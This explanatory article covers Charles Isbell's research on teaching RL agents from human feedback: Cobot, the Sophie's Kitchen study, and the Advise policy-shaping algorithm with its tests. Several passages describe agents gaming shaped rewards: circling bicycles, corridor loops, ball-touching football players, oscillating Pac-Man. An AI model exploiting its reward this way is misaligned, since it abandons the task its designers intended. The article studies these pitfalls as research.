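# Charles Isbell's research on interactive machine learning and policy shaping from human feedback

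## Why is a person's praise or blame hard for a learning agent to use?

Charles Lee Isbell Jr. is an American computer scientist who studies artificial intelligence, particularly software that learns while interacting with people. With the roboticist Andrea Thomaz and their students at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), he developed policy shaping, which lets people with no technical training teach a software agent by telling it "right" or "wrong". Policy shaping treats each of these critiques as evidence about which action is best, whereas earlier methods treated them as rewards for the agent to collect. Isbell, first author Shane Griffith and others introduced the idea and an algorithm for it, Advise, in a 2013 paper.

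Isbell earned his first degree at Georgia Tech and his doctorate at MIT in 1998, then joined AT&T Labs, where he did the earliest work described here. He returned to Georgia Tech in 2002, became dean of computing in 2019, and became provost of the University of Wisconsin-Madison in 2023. He has been chancellor of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign since July 2025, according to the university's *Office of the Chancellor* page.

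### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error to choose actions that bring the most reward over time. Take a small grid game. An agent starts in one corner of a four-by-four board and has to reach a goal in the opposite corner. Its state is the square it stands on, its actions are steps north, south, east and west, and every step costs one point. That score is the task reward: it comes from the game, whatever anybody watching may think. (Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, uses a harder version in which a step goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise.)

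A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. Many agents find a good one by way of Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Two squares from the goal, a step towards it costs one point and leaves one more step to pay for, so the right value is −2. A step away costs one point and leaves three more, so the right value is −4. The agent knows neither number at the start. In Q-learning, a standard method, it begins with arbitrary guesses and corrects them after each step:

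Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate could settle early on a bad route, so it must also explore by trying actions that look worse. Exploration is slow. Information about the goal's reward spreads backwards through the Q-values about one square at a time, and in a large world where reward is rare, the agent may wander for a very long time before it finds any. A person who can see the whole board and say "good" after the second step should save it most of that wandering.

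### The circling bicycle

The obvious way to use a person's "good" is reward shaping, which turns it into a number and adds it to the task reward. If R is the task reward and F is the added number, the agent learns from R + F. The designer hopes that the best policy for this sum is also the best policy for the task.

Extra rewards meant to guide an agent can teach it the wrong behaviour. Klassen gives the example of a short corridor where each step loses one point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds three points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns two points and a step back still loses one, so the agent gains a point each time it steps forward and back, and it can do this for ever. Without discounting, that earns more than any number of arrivals at the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a similar problem with a simulated bicycle in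 *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example from robot football, where rewarding a player for getting to the ball can make touching it worth more than scoring.

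Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be anything but works best as a rough guess at how good the state is. Then pay the agent the change in potential on each move:

F(s, a, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential in the corridor rises by three with each square, a step forward still earns the bonus of three, but a step back now loses three. A round trip therefore gains nothing from the bonus and loses two points, as it did at the start. This kind of shaping always lowers the optimal Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may produce a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

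The theorem helps a designer who writes F in advance, but it is much less useful to a person giving feedback as the agent learns. A teacher who says "good" when the agent moves forward and stays quiet when it moves back gives the same three-point bonus that caused the problem in the corridor. To satisfy the theorem, she would have to take back as much praise on every backward step as she gave on the forward one, and it is hard to imagine anyone doing that.

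### Cobot

Isbell had already spent months watching how people praise a program. In 2000, while he was at AT&T Labs, he, Shelton and three other co-authors let the users of an online community train a software agent by reward and punishment, an experiment they describe in *Cobot*.

The community was LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users talked, moved between rooms that other users had written, and acted by typing verbs. For example, typing "comfort buster" told everyone in the room that you had comforted Buster. Cobot was a program that logged in like any other user. It arrived in September 1999 and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held between five and twenty people.

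At first Cobot only responded to users. It counted who did what to whom, and answered questions such as who a user's most frequent companions were. This service was popular, so Cobot already had many users when the learning experiment began. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a longer account, reports that interactions with Cobot rose from three in every thousand Living Room events to more than fifty once the service opened. Isbell, who went by HFh there, spent much of that period explaining the program and handling requests for new features.

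On 10 May 2000 a new version began to act unprompted. Every few minutes it picked one of nine actions:

- It could stay silent.
- It could open a topic in four ways: by proposing sports, by proposing politics, or by quoting a sentence from the sports pages or the political pages of the Boston Globe.
- It could start a "roll call" in two ways. In this local word game someone announces, say, "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who agrees joins in. Cobot took either a noun or a verb phrase from recent talk.
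- It could remark on the state of the room ("It sure is quiet").
- It could introduce two users it had never seen interact.

LambdaMOO has no score, so there was no task reward to shape, and Cobot's only reward came from users. Anyone could type the verbs *reward* and *punish*, which gave Cobot a positive or negative number. The team also counted some verbs people already used on one another, such as *hug* for approval and *spank* for disapproval, as weaker signals of the same kind. Cobot credited any feedback to its most recent unprompted action, and the learning algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier states and actions. Sometimes the wrong action got the credit. Cobot also answered questions, and a user who liked an answer might type *reward* and unknowingly endorse an unrelated remark about politics.

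The team had to decide whose approval counted. They learned a separate policy for each user, rather than one set of values for the whole community, and had Cobot act on a mixture of the policies of whoever was in the room. They gave three reasons. First, people differ, and a single learner would have had to learn that who is present matters more than nearly anything else. Second, training data was scarce, at under 700 events a month, and users would lose interest unless their efforts showed quickly. A state that recorded which of some 250 people were present would have been far too large to learn about at that rate. Third, the team correctly expected a few enthusiasts to do much of the training, and did not want to impose those users' tastes on everyone else.

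Cobot's policy for each user could depend on how active the user was, how many of their usual companions were present, which groups of verbs were in use, which room Cobot was in, and whether its roll call material had gone stale.

By 10 October Cobot had taken 63,123 unprompted actions, about one every three and a half minutes. Of these, 3,171, or one in twenty, drew some reward or punishment. The feedback was spread very unevenly among 254 users. While 218 of them gave feedback 20 times or fewer, 15 gave it 50 times or more. One person, called User M in the paper, gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

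Cobot learned almost nothing from most users. Their policies stayed close to uniform, with each action at about 0.11, because they had given too little feedback or had no steady preference. Cobot did learn from a few devoted users. The policy for User M chose roll calls with probability 0.99, and the policy for User S, who had only 69 events, chose social commentary with probability 0.38. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards roll calls when M entered the room and shifted back when M left. Some policies also captured finer distinctions. User O especially disliked repetitive roll calls, and User P, who used to follow Cobot to its home room and train it there, seemed to want different things from it in private.

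### Why the reward fell

Cobot's average reward fell during the same months in which it was learning what M and S liked, although a rising average reward is the usual sign of success in RL.

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that users' preferences changed while the agent was learning them. LambdaMOO's users prized novelty, and a trick that delighted them in May could irritate them by August. The second is that once Cobot behaved as they wished, users saw no need to keep rewarding correct actions or to punish the odd mistake. The team also plotted the total amount of feedback, counting reward and punishment alike, and that fell too. If users had grown to dislike Cobot, they would have punished it more, but the plot shows them giving less feedback overall.

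Both explanations are uncertain. Isbell and his colleagues concede that drift is hard to quantify in such a place, and their strong evidence for the second effect comes from two people, M and S. Both might have tired of typing *reward*, however well Cobot was doing. Nobody could rerun the experiment with the same crowd in the same mood. But the reason for the silence hardly matters for a learner that takes feedback at face value. Suppose a plain Q-learning agent has come to value an action at 1 because a user always rewarded it, and the user, now content, says nothing. If the agent treats silence as a reward of zero, and nothing else of value follows the action, the user's contentment causes it to unlearn the behaviour. At a learning rate of 0.3, the estimate drops to 0.7, then 0.49, and after five silent rounds to about 0.17.

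### Teaching Sophie to bake

Cobot's users were regulars who were playing, and no one had given them a task to teach it. Before she worked with Isbell, Thomaz ran a more controlled study at the MIT Media Lab. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, she, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They were testing an assumption in earlier work, including the work on Cobot, that the rewards people give are the kind of signal an RL algorithm is designed to use.

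Sophie's kitchen held flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. She could move left or right between shelf, table and oven, pick things up, put them down, and use one thing on another. The task had about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, lost her a point and ended the attempt. Sophie learned by ordinary Q-learning. Participants could send her a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse up or down, but they could not tell her what to do. They could also click on an object to mark the reward as being about it. Sophie's algorithm ignored these marks, but the researchers used them to see what people meant. Participants trained her for as long as they liked and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake she could then make alone.

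All but one of the 18 people succeeded, so treating human feedback as reward can work. But they used the reward channel in ways that did not match the algorithm's assumptions.

Many people used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. In RL, a reward concerns the current state or what the agent has just done, and the instructions described people's messages as feedback. Yet for eight people, fewer than half of the rewards they attached to objects concerned the object Sophie had last used. In the clearest case, 15 of the 18 people praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie faced it. She had done nothing with either, so the praise can only have meant "pick that up". The algorithm instead recorded it as a reward for standing in front of the object.

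People also praised more than they blamed, with positive rewards making up 69.8% of a participant's total on average. Most participants already favored praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing much that deserved it. Some told interviewers they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also stop scolding a Q-learning agent because it shows no visible reaction, so scolding seems to have no effect. Whatever the cause, a teacher who praises often and blames rarely is giving the kind of reward that made the bicycle go in circles, though the study did not look for such loops.

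The last finding conflicts with the Cobot results, which had led the researchers to expect less feedback as people got used to the task. Instead, people gave more. They gave on average 0.77 rewards per action over a whole session, and by the third quarter many were giving about one or more per action. In interviews they said they sent more messages once they realised the messages were helping. Use of the marked rewards fell, as many people tried them early, saw no effect and stopped.

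The two results need not conflict. The kitchen study used paid sessions with a cake to finish, while the LambdaMOO study ran for five months in a chat room. Sophie's teachers also stopped when they judged her ready, which is roughly when M and S began to give less feedback. But an RL algorithm treats reward as a fixed function of state and action. The amount of feedback fell in LambdaMOO as the learner improved, and rose in the kitchen as the teachers came to believe that the learner was responding to them. The same action in the same state could later earn a different reward because the person had changed their mind about the learner.

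One remedy is to give people more kinds of signals. Thomaz and colleagues planned a second version of Sophie with separate signals for guidance and general encouragement, and an "undo" response to negative feedback. The MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page reports that agents built around these habits did learn faster. But untrained teachers will often give only "right" or "wrong", the least feedback a teacher can offer. User M knew that M wanted roll calls, and Sophie's teachers knew how to make a cake. Their feedback reflected that knowledge even where adding it up as points misled the agent. If a "good" is not an amount of reward, the agent needs another way to interpret it and decide what to do.

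## How does policy shaping turn "right" and "wrong" into a choice of action?

Advise treats each critique as evidence that shifts the odds that an action is right, and the size of the shift depends on how often critiques are wrong. *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, assumes that the teacher knows the right action but that noise sometimes corrupts her feedback. The consistency C measures this noise as the probability that a critique agrees with the best policy. The feedback likelihood L is the probability that she comments on an action at all. Advise needs a value for C but not for L, because silence adds no label and leaves the agent's estimate unchanged. The agent therefore doesn't unlearn what it was taught when a contented teacher stops commenting, as some of Cobot's users seem to have done.

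### From labels to probabilities

For every action in every state, Advise keeps a count D, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. Suppose an action has u "rights" and v "wrongs". If the action is good, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 − C, so the chance of this record is proportional to C^u (1 − C)^v. If the action is bad, the two probabilities change places. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule compares the two cases, and the common factors cancel until only the difference D = u − v remains:

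P(good) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

With C = 0.8, one "right" raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94. If the first response is "wrong" instead, the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Ten "rights" and eight "wrongs" give the same probability as two "rights" alone.

This formula judges each action separately, so several actions in a state can be good at once. For their experiments Griffith and colleagues assumed that the teacher has one best action in mind for each state. For action a to be that one, a must be good and all the others must not be:

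weight(a) = C^D(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of D over the other actions)

Dividing every weight by (1 − C) raised to the sum of D over all the actions changes nothing once the weights are scaled to add up to one. That leaves a much simpler rule:

weight(a) ∝ (C / (1 − C))^D(a)

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) gives a shorter form of Advise, in which each "right" multiplies an action's weight by C / (1 − C) and each "wrong" divides it by the same amount. This ratio is 4 for a teacher with C = 0.8 and about 1.2 for a teacher with C = 0.55. At C = 0.5 the ratio is 1, so the teacher's labels have no effect.

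If three actions have D = 2, −1 and 0, and the teacher has C = 0.8, the actions' weights are 4² = 16, 4⁻¹ = 0.25 and 4⁰ = 1. These weights give probabilities of about 0.93, 0.01 and 0.06, which make up the feedback policy, Advise's estimate of what the teacher would do.

Assuming a single best action makes each label more informative, because a "right" for one action is also evidence against the others. Under the first formula, the same three actions score 0.94, 0.2 and 0.5, which become 0.57, 0.12 and 0.30 when scaled to sum to one. With that formula, no amount of praise could make the first action more than twice as likely as the third, which has received no feedback.

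### Adding what the agent has learned for itself

The agent also learns from the task reward, and Advise can combine that learning with human feedback only once both are expressed as a probability for each action. Ordinary Q-learning gives one number per action, with no indication of how sure the agent is. Griffith and colleagues therefore used a method that Dearden, Friedman and Russell introduced in *Bayesian Q-learning* (1998). It keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value, which narrows as the agent gains experience of the action. The agent can choose an action by drawing one value at random from each distribution and taking the action with the highest value. Griffith and colleagues repeated the draw many times and counted how often each action had the highest value. The resulting shares give the probability that each action is best, and these probabilities are the agent's own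 policy.

Advise multiplies the two policies, action by action, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the agent's own policy gives the three actions probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a mild preference for the second. Multiplying by the feedback weights of 16, 0.25 and 1 gives 3.2, 0.125 and 0.3, which rescale to about 0.88, 0.03 and 0.08. Two "rights" and a "wrong" are enough to make the agent favour the first action instead. They would not be enough if the agent's experience had put 0.998 on the second action and 0.001 on each of the others, since the second would still end up with about 0.94.

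The agent still learns its Q-values from the task reward alone, so it gains no reward by going in circles to collect "right" labels. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) therefore classifies policy shaping as guidance that works alongside the reward, separate from methods that add to it.

Multiplying the two policies is correct only if they are independent evidence about which action is best, and they may not be. A teacher who says "wrong" because she has just seen the score drop is repeating something the agent has already learned from its reward, so the product counts it twice. The labels are also supposed to be independent of one another, but Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, point out that a person who misjudges an action once may well do so again. With C = 0.8, making the same mistake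 three times multiplies the action's weight by 64, although it reflects a single misunderstanding. Bayesian Q-learning has a similar weakness. Dearden and colleagues treat the Q-values as independent but acknowledge that they probably are not, since the value of one state depends on the values of the states that follow it.

### Tests with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. Pac-Man had a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost. The agent gained 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating both, and it lost 500 for being caught and one point per time step. In Frogger, a frog had to cross a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards, gaining 500 points if it succeeded and losing 500 if it failed.

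The teacher was an oracle, a program that stands in for a person. The best action in every state was marked beforehand. The oracle gave feedback with probability L, and its feedback agreed with the markings with probability C. Where a state had several equally good actions, the team took 10 points off the task reward for all but one of them. The experiments therefore had only one best action per state, and could not show what happens when there are several.

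The rivals came from earlier work on the same problem. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, had compared ways of adding human feedback to RL on two standard control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. They found that feedback helped more when it acted directly on the choice of action, and less when it altered what the agent learned about values. Their two best methods and the traditional one became the comparison:

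- Action Biasing adds a feedback score to the Q-values at the moment of choosing, and leaves the learned Q-values alone.
- Control Sharing takes the action with the highest feedback score some of the time, and otherwise lets the RL algorithm choose.
- Reward Shaping adds the feedback score to the task reward.

Griffith and colleagues set up all three rival methods to turn "right" into a fixed positive number and "wrong" into its negative. Another number, which rises with each label and decays over time, sets how much influence the feedback has. The team tuned these settings by hand for a perfect teacher and kept them for the imperfect ones.

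Each method played 500 runs of 300 games. The scores below show the total reward over a run, on a scale where 0 is Bayesian Q-learning without a teacher and 1 is the maximum possible.

| Teacher | Game | Advise | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Reduced consistency (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
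| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

(The paper's own table prints the L and C values of the two "reduced" settings under each other's headings, but its text and learning curves have them the right way round.)

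Advise came first in six of the eight cases, and its clearest advantage was in avoiding harm from poor feedback. With a teacher barely better than chance, it did about as well as an agent with no teacher, while in Pac-Man all three rivals did worse than the untaught agent. Action Biasing beat Advise twice. In Frogger with reduced consistency, the gap was only 0.03, well within the spread of the results. In Pac-Man with the moderate teacher, Action Biasing scored almost twice as much as Advise, and Reward Shaping also scored slightly more. Griffith and colleagues suggest that Action Biasing generally gives feedback too much weight, but that here the excess pushed the agent further towards the goal.

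Reward Shaping also caused loops like those seen with the simulated bicycle. In Frogger, the team had to cut the reward for a "right" to one point, because a larger reward could make the agent loop forever when feedback was imperfect. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came close enough to drive it away.

The comparison slightly favored Advise, because the team gave it the true value of C in each setting, while the rival methods kept settings chosen for a teacher who never erred. Griffith and colleagues acknowledged this and reran Action Biasing with a "right" worth 0, 500 or 1,000 points. Large values worked well with the moderate teacher. With the unreliable teacher in Pac-Man, 1,000 points did very badly and 0, which means ignoring the teacher, did best. A well-tuned Action Biasing might therefore close much of the gap, but it would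 need retuning for each new teacher.

The rivals' settings also depended on the size of the game. The team enlarged Frogger to a six-by-six grid with four cars and 33,360 states, and ran it for 50,000 games with the moderate oracle. Advise still learned faster than the agent without a teacher. The other three methods, with their settings unchanged, made almost no difference. The influence of feedback faded at a rate chosen for a small board, and the larger game took much longer to learn. Slower fading would have helped them, but again only after more tuning by hand. Advise's one setting describes the teacher, so it stayed the same when the board grew. (The agent underneath was not free of tuning either: Bayesian Q-learning explored too little, and the team adjusted its exploration by hand for each game.)

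### Misjudging the teacher

Nobody knows C in advance when the teacher is a real person. Griffith and colleagues tested the effect of giving Advise the wrong value, using an oracle whose true consistency was 0.8. An estimate of 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit, as expected from the formula, because each label then changes an action's weight by a factor of only 1.2 instead of the correct 4. With an estimate of 1.0, the agent learned faster than it did with the true value. This fits the success of Action Biasing with the same teacher in Pac-Man, where too much trust also helped.

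Overestimating C is risky, though. As the estimate approaches 1, the ratio C / (1 − C) grows without limit, and the feedback policy puts all its weight on whichever action has the highest count. If the teacher comments rarely, one mistaken "right" can outweigh the agent's own experience and keep it choosing a bad action. In the conference paper, Griffith and colleagues recommend using the closest overestimate of C, a refinement one of the paper's reviewers proposed. In a shorter version, they advise only getting as close to the true value as possible.

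Later tests support the shorter version's advice. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) used the same five-by-five Pac-Man. They held the estimate of consistency at 0.8 while varying the true value, and found that a wrong estimate severely damaged performance. Erskine and colleagues found the same in 2025, with true values from 0.8 down to 0.2.

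Griffith and colleagues had said that the main remaining task was to estimate C during learning, and Yamagata and colleagues did this. Their method starts with a guess at C, works out how likely each action is to be best, and then checks how often the teacher's labels agree with that. Suppose an action has three "rights" and one "wrong", and the agent thinks it 90% likely to be best. The expected share of correct labels is (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) / 4 = 0.7. That becomes the new guess for this action, and the calculation repeats until the guess settles. The method then averages the estimates over the states and actions the agent meets. With eight simulated teachers of very different quality, the estimates converged on the true values. In the tests by Erskine and colleagues, however, the best result came from an agent that was given the correct C at the start instead of having to learn it.

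### The reviewers' objections

*Policy Shaping* appeared at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which posted three anonymous reviews and the authors' reply on the paper's page. All three reviewers thought the work was sound, but they questioned how much of it was new and how widely it would apply.

One reviewer complained that the games were too easy. Isbell and his coauthors replied that simple games let them vary the teacher systematically and see how each method responded. That justifies the design, but it doesn't show whether a person could give enough feedback for anything larger. Advise keeps a separate count for every action in every state, so a label given in one state doesn't help in a similar one. In the larger Frogger game, the oracle commented on half of the agent's actions over 50,000 games, which is at least tens of thousands of labels. Another reviewer had asked for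 tests with feedback on fewer than 1% of actions, but the lowest rate in the paper is 10%.

Two reviewers questioned the assumption of a single best action. The authors replied that Advise can work without it, and that even with it, an action the teacher approves of will become more likely relative to those she does not. For example, if two actions each have D = 2 and a third has no labels, the weights are 16, 16 and 1, so the agent nearly always takes one of the two good actions and chooses each equally often. Problems arise when a teacher calls a good action "wrong" because she had another in mind. The authors expected people to favour one action in most states, but offered no evidence.

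Training in stages raised a harder question, because Advise treats a change in the trainer's standards as inconsistency. To teach a rat to pull a chain, for example, a trainer first rewards it for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Isbell and his coauthors replied that the early labels steer exploration, and that after the labels stop, the agent should act on what it has learned from the task reward.

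This reply is only partly right. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that ordinary people shift their standards in the same way, praising or blaming the same action depending on what the learner did before. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest path without crossing a forbidden area. Everyone eventually saw the dog take the same safe but roundabout route, and rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 among people who had just watched the dog cross the forbidden area, −18.3 among those who had already seen it take the roundabout route, and −10.8 among those who had seen it take the shortest path.

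Advise cannot represent a teacher's change of mind. Five early "rights" followed by five "wrongs" leave D at zero, which means no evidence either way, although the teacher now clearly disapproves. If she instead praises the action five times and then falls silent, at C = 0.8 its weight stays 1,024 times what it would have been without the praise. The agent's own experience of the task reward may outweigh this in time, as the authors said, but the feedback will still be misleading.

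A reviewer also objected that D is itself a value, so Advise converts feedback into numbers as other methods do. Isbell and his co-authors correctly replied that the agent never treats D as a reward to maximise. But despite the different names, Advise is close to Action Biasing, as they conceded to a different reviewer. Suppose an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), a common rule in which the temperature τ sets how much it explores. Multiplying by (C / (1 − C))^D then has exactly the same effect as adding τ · D · ln(C / (1 − C)) to the Q-value when choosing, which is Action Biasing with a particular bonus per label. Advise contributes a way to calculate that bonus from the teacher's reliability, whereas Knox and Stone had to find it by trial and error.

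The same reviewer asked why the teacher should not simply demonstrate the task, since an agent shown the best action in every state could start from a very good policy. The criticism is fair for these experiments, because the oracle already knew those actions. The authors replied that people may recognise a bad move without being able to play the whole game well, and may be confident only in some situations. That is a good reason to study critique, but these experiments could not test it because they used an oracle instead of people.

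### Comments that arrive late

Griffith and colleagues also did not address how to work out which action a comment refers to. In their experiments, every comment applied to the action just taken. But people need time to react, usually 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to MacGlashan and colleagues. MacGlashan's robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had typically taken 6 to 24 more actions by the time a comment reached it. The team therefore applied each comment to the action taken six steps earlier.

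One of the NIPS reviewers thought Advise might handle delayed feedback better than competing methods because it already allows for mistaken labels. It would handle delays that scattered labels at random, but a teacher who is always half a second late will keep crediting the same wrong action in the same situation, and Advise would count each repetition as new evidence. Griffith and colleagues suggested starting with Knox and Stone's method for spreading feedback over several recent actions, but did not build it into Advise.

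## What happened when real people did the teaching?

Two years after the first tests of Advise, volunteers replaced the oracle, a program that already knew how to win, and taught better than one. Cederborg and three coauthors, including Isbell and Thomaz, had expected people to give useful critique but not to match an oracle.

### Judging Pac-Man from a video

The 2015 experiment separated teaching from learning. The researchers played Pac-Man, winning some games and losing others, and turned the games into five-minute videos. Twenty-six volunteers from the campus community then judged the moves. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move, and the viewer could press "c" for a correct action, "b" for a bad one, or nothing. The pause largely avoided the problem of late feedback. Everyone judged the same moves, so no one could teach better merely by seeing more informative games.

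Each volunteer played the game for five minutes and judged a practice video. They then judged two videos, each on a different board, without instructions about silence. Next, the researchers told them that the study was really about silence. They told 13 people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups then judged the same two videos again, mirrored left to right so that the games looked new.

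Agents then learned from each person's labels using ordinary Q-learning combined with Advise. Each agent received all of one person's labels before its first game, then played 1,000 games. The team set C at 0.7 for every teacher and used the form of Advise that evaluates each action separately, so one "right" label raised an action's probability of being good from 0.5 to 0.7. Even an agent with no teacher eventually learned to win on these boards, so the team scored each agent by its average performance over all 1,000 games. A higher score mostly means faster learning.

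| Source of critique | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, open instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

With open instructions, people improved on the untaught agent twice as much as the oracle did on the first board and three times as much on the second. Yet some of them pressed the wrong button, looked away from the screen or judged moves they imagined Pac-Man was about to make, according to Sahni, Harrison and colleagues in *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, a later paper from the same group.

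The oracle was limited to one way of winning. The team had run Q-learning until it found a policy that always won, and the oracle labeled a recorded move "right" if it matched that policy and "wrong" if it didn't. When the researchers looked through the labels, they found that the oracle had marked good moves from other winning strategies as wrong, whereas a person could approve of several good strategies. The oracle was still useful, because it never labeled walking into the ghost "right", and it gave the correct label wherever only one move would escape.

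The fixed videos probably made this weakness worse, because the oracle could comment only on moves the researchers had made. When they won with a different strategy from the oracle's, it labeled their good moves "wrong" and could not label the moves in its own strategy "right", since the videos didn't show them. An agent learning live would eventually have tried those moves and received a "right". The oracle also gave no feedback on moves absent from its own training, so it may have given less feedback than people did.

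The published margins of error make the people's scores look more precise than they are. Cederborg and colleagues report 462 ± 1 and 413 ± 4, but they ran 30 learning episodes on each person's labels and counted all 780 as separate samples. Repeating runs on one person's labels makes that person's score more precise but doesn't measure how much people differ. Counting the 26 people as the samples widens the margins to at most about ±6 and ±22, and the oracle's scores of 444 and 372 still lie well outside them. However, the oracle was built from one winning policy, and its 100 runs don't show how an oracle built from a different one would have scored.

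### Several good routes

People may have won because they approved of every good strategy, so the group tested whether a teacher should always do this, using simple grid tasks that had more than one best policy. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues report in *Policy shaping in domains with multiple optimal policies* (2016) that when one part of the grid was risky to explore, 60% of participants preferred to discourage the agent from going there, while 40% said they had no preference.

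Sahni and colleagues tested which habit works better by writing oracles that followed different strategies and commented on 30% of moves. In their "pits" task, two equally short routes lead to a goal worth 10 points, but one runs beside pits. Falling into a pit loses 10 points and ends the attempt. An agent that already knew the way would do equally well on either route, but a learning agent sometimes moves at random and can fall in.

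As expected, agents learned fastest from a teacher that favoured the safe route. But a teacher that favoured the risky route, towards the pits, still did better than one that approved both. Over 1,000 runs, the average reward with the risky-route teacher was no longer measurably below the maximum by about episode 109, compared with 177 for the teacher that approved both. The routes split at a single square, so a teacher that favours one there saves the agent from exploring half the grid.

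The result changed with the task:

- On a larger grid with pits, 57 squares had two equally good moves, which makes 2⁵⁷ best policies. A teacher that knew only one safe path was less useful here than one that favoured the safe side but could comment anywhere, because a beginner rarely stayed on the path. It still did better than the teacher that approved every good move.
- With walls instead of pits, all the strategies did about equally well on a small grid. On a large one, approving every good move was slightly the best and commenting on a single path was the worst. Replacing a tenth of the agent's moves with random ones hardly changed the order.
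- When the agent started each attempt at a random place on the large grid with pits, approving every good move came out among the best. So did an adaptive strategy, which begins the same way and then increasingly favours the moves the agent has used most. The teacher that favoured the risky side overtook the safe-side teacher after about 15 episodes, because its agents had learned to walk beside the pits and could cope when they started there.

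Approving everything therefore helps when the agent must act well almost anywhere, but wastes effort when it needs only one route. This may help explain the Pac-Man result, since the ghost turned at random at junctions and could force the agent into many different positions. It also means the 60% who warned the agent away from danger were helping it only if it would never have to start there. Sahni and colleagues say they do not know how far their findings extend beyond small grids.

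### Reading silence

The 26 Pac-Man teachers were silent about 30% of the time on average. Advise normally ignores silence, but Cederborg and colleagues also tried counting each silence as a "right" or as a "wrong". Counting it as "right" improved learning on both boards. It also worked better than counting it as "wrong" for people who had been told that silence would mean disapproval.

The researchers ran a check that weakens the case that people are silent when they are content, as some of Cobot's users seem to have been. They gave one agent a "right" for every recorded move and another a "wrong" for every recorded move, regardless of what the teachers had said, and the first did significantly better. The recorded moves came from games the researchers had played, and they were better than chance, since the researchers won some of those games and a player moving at random nearly always dies.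 Treating silence as approval raises the agent's estimate of the probability that a recorded move is right to 0.7, while the estimate for moves nobody has judged stays at 0.5. The agent is then partly imitating the researchers' play, which helps whatever the teacher meant. Separating the two explanations would take tasks in which the recorded moves are mostly bad, and the researchers say they would need to test a wider range of tasks.

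The instructions seemed to matter too. People told that silence meant approval gave worse labels than they had before, and on the second board their agents did no better than the oracle's. Perhaps they stopped pressing "c" for ordinary good moves, so an agent that ignores silence would have missed many useful labels. Some agents on that board learned to grab the central pellet first, which earned points immediately but could leave them trapped by the ghost. A few did not settle on a good policy until around game 750. People told that silence meant disapproval did almost as well as they had under open instructions.

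This finding is weaker than the comparison with the oracle. The two instruction groups differ by 12 points on one board and 39 on the other. If each of the 13 people in a group counts as one observation, the margins of error on those differences could be as large as ±14 and ±42 points, so chance might explain both. Everyone also worked under the open instructions first, so practice or boredom could have affected the later labels.

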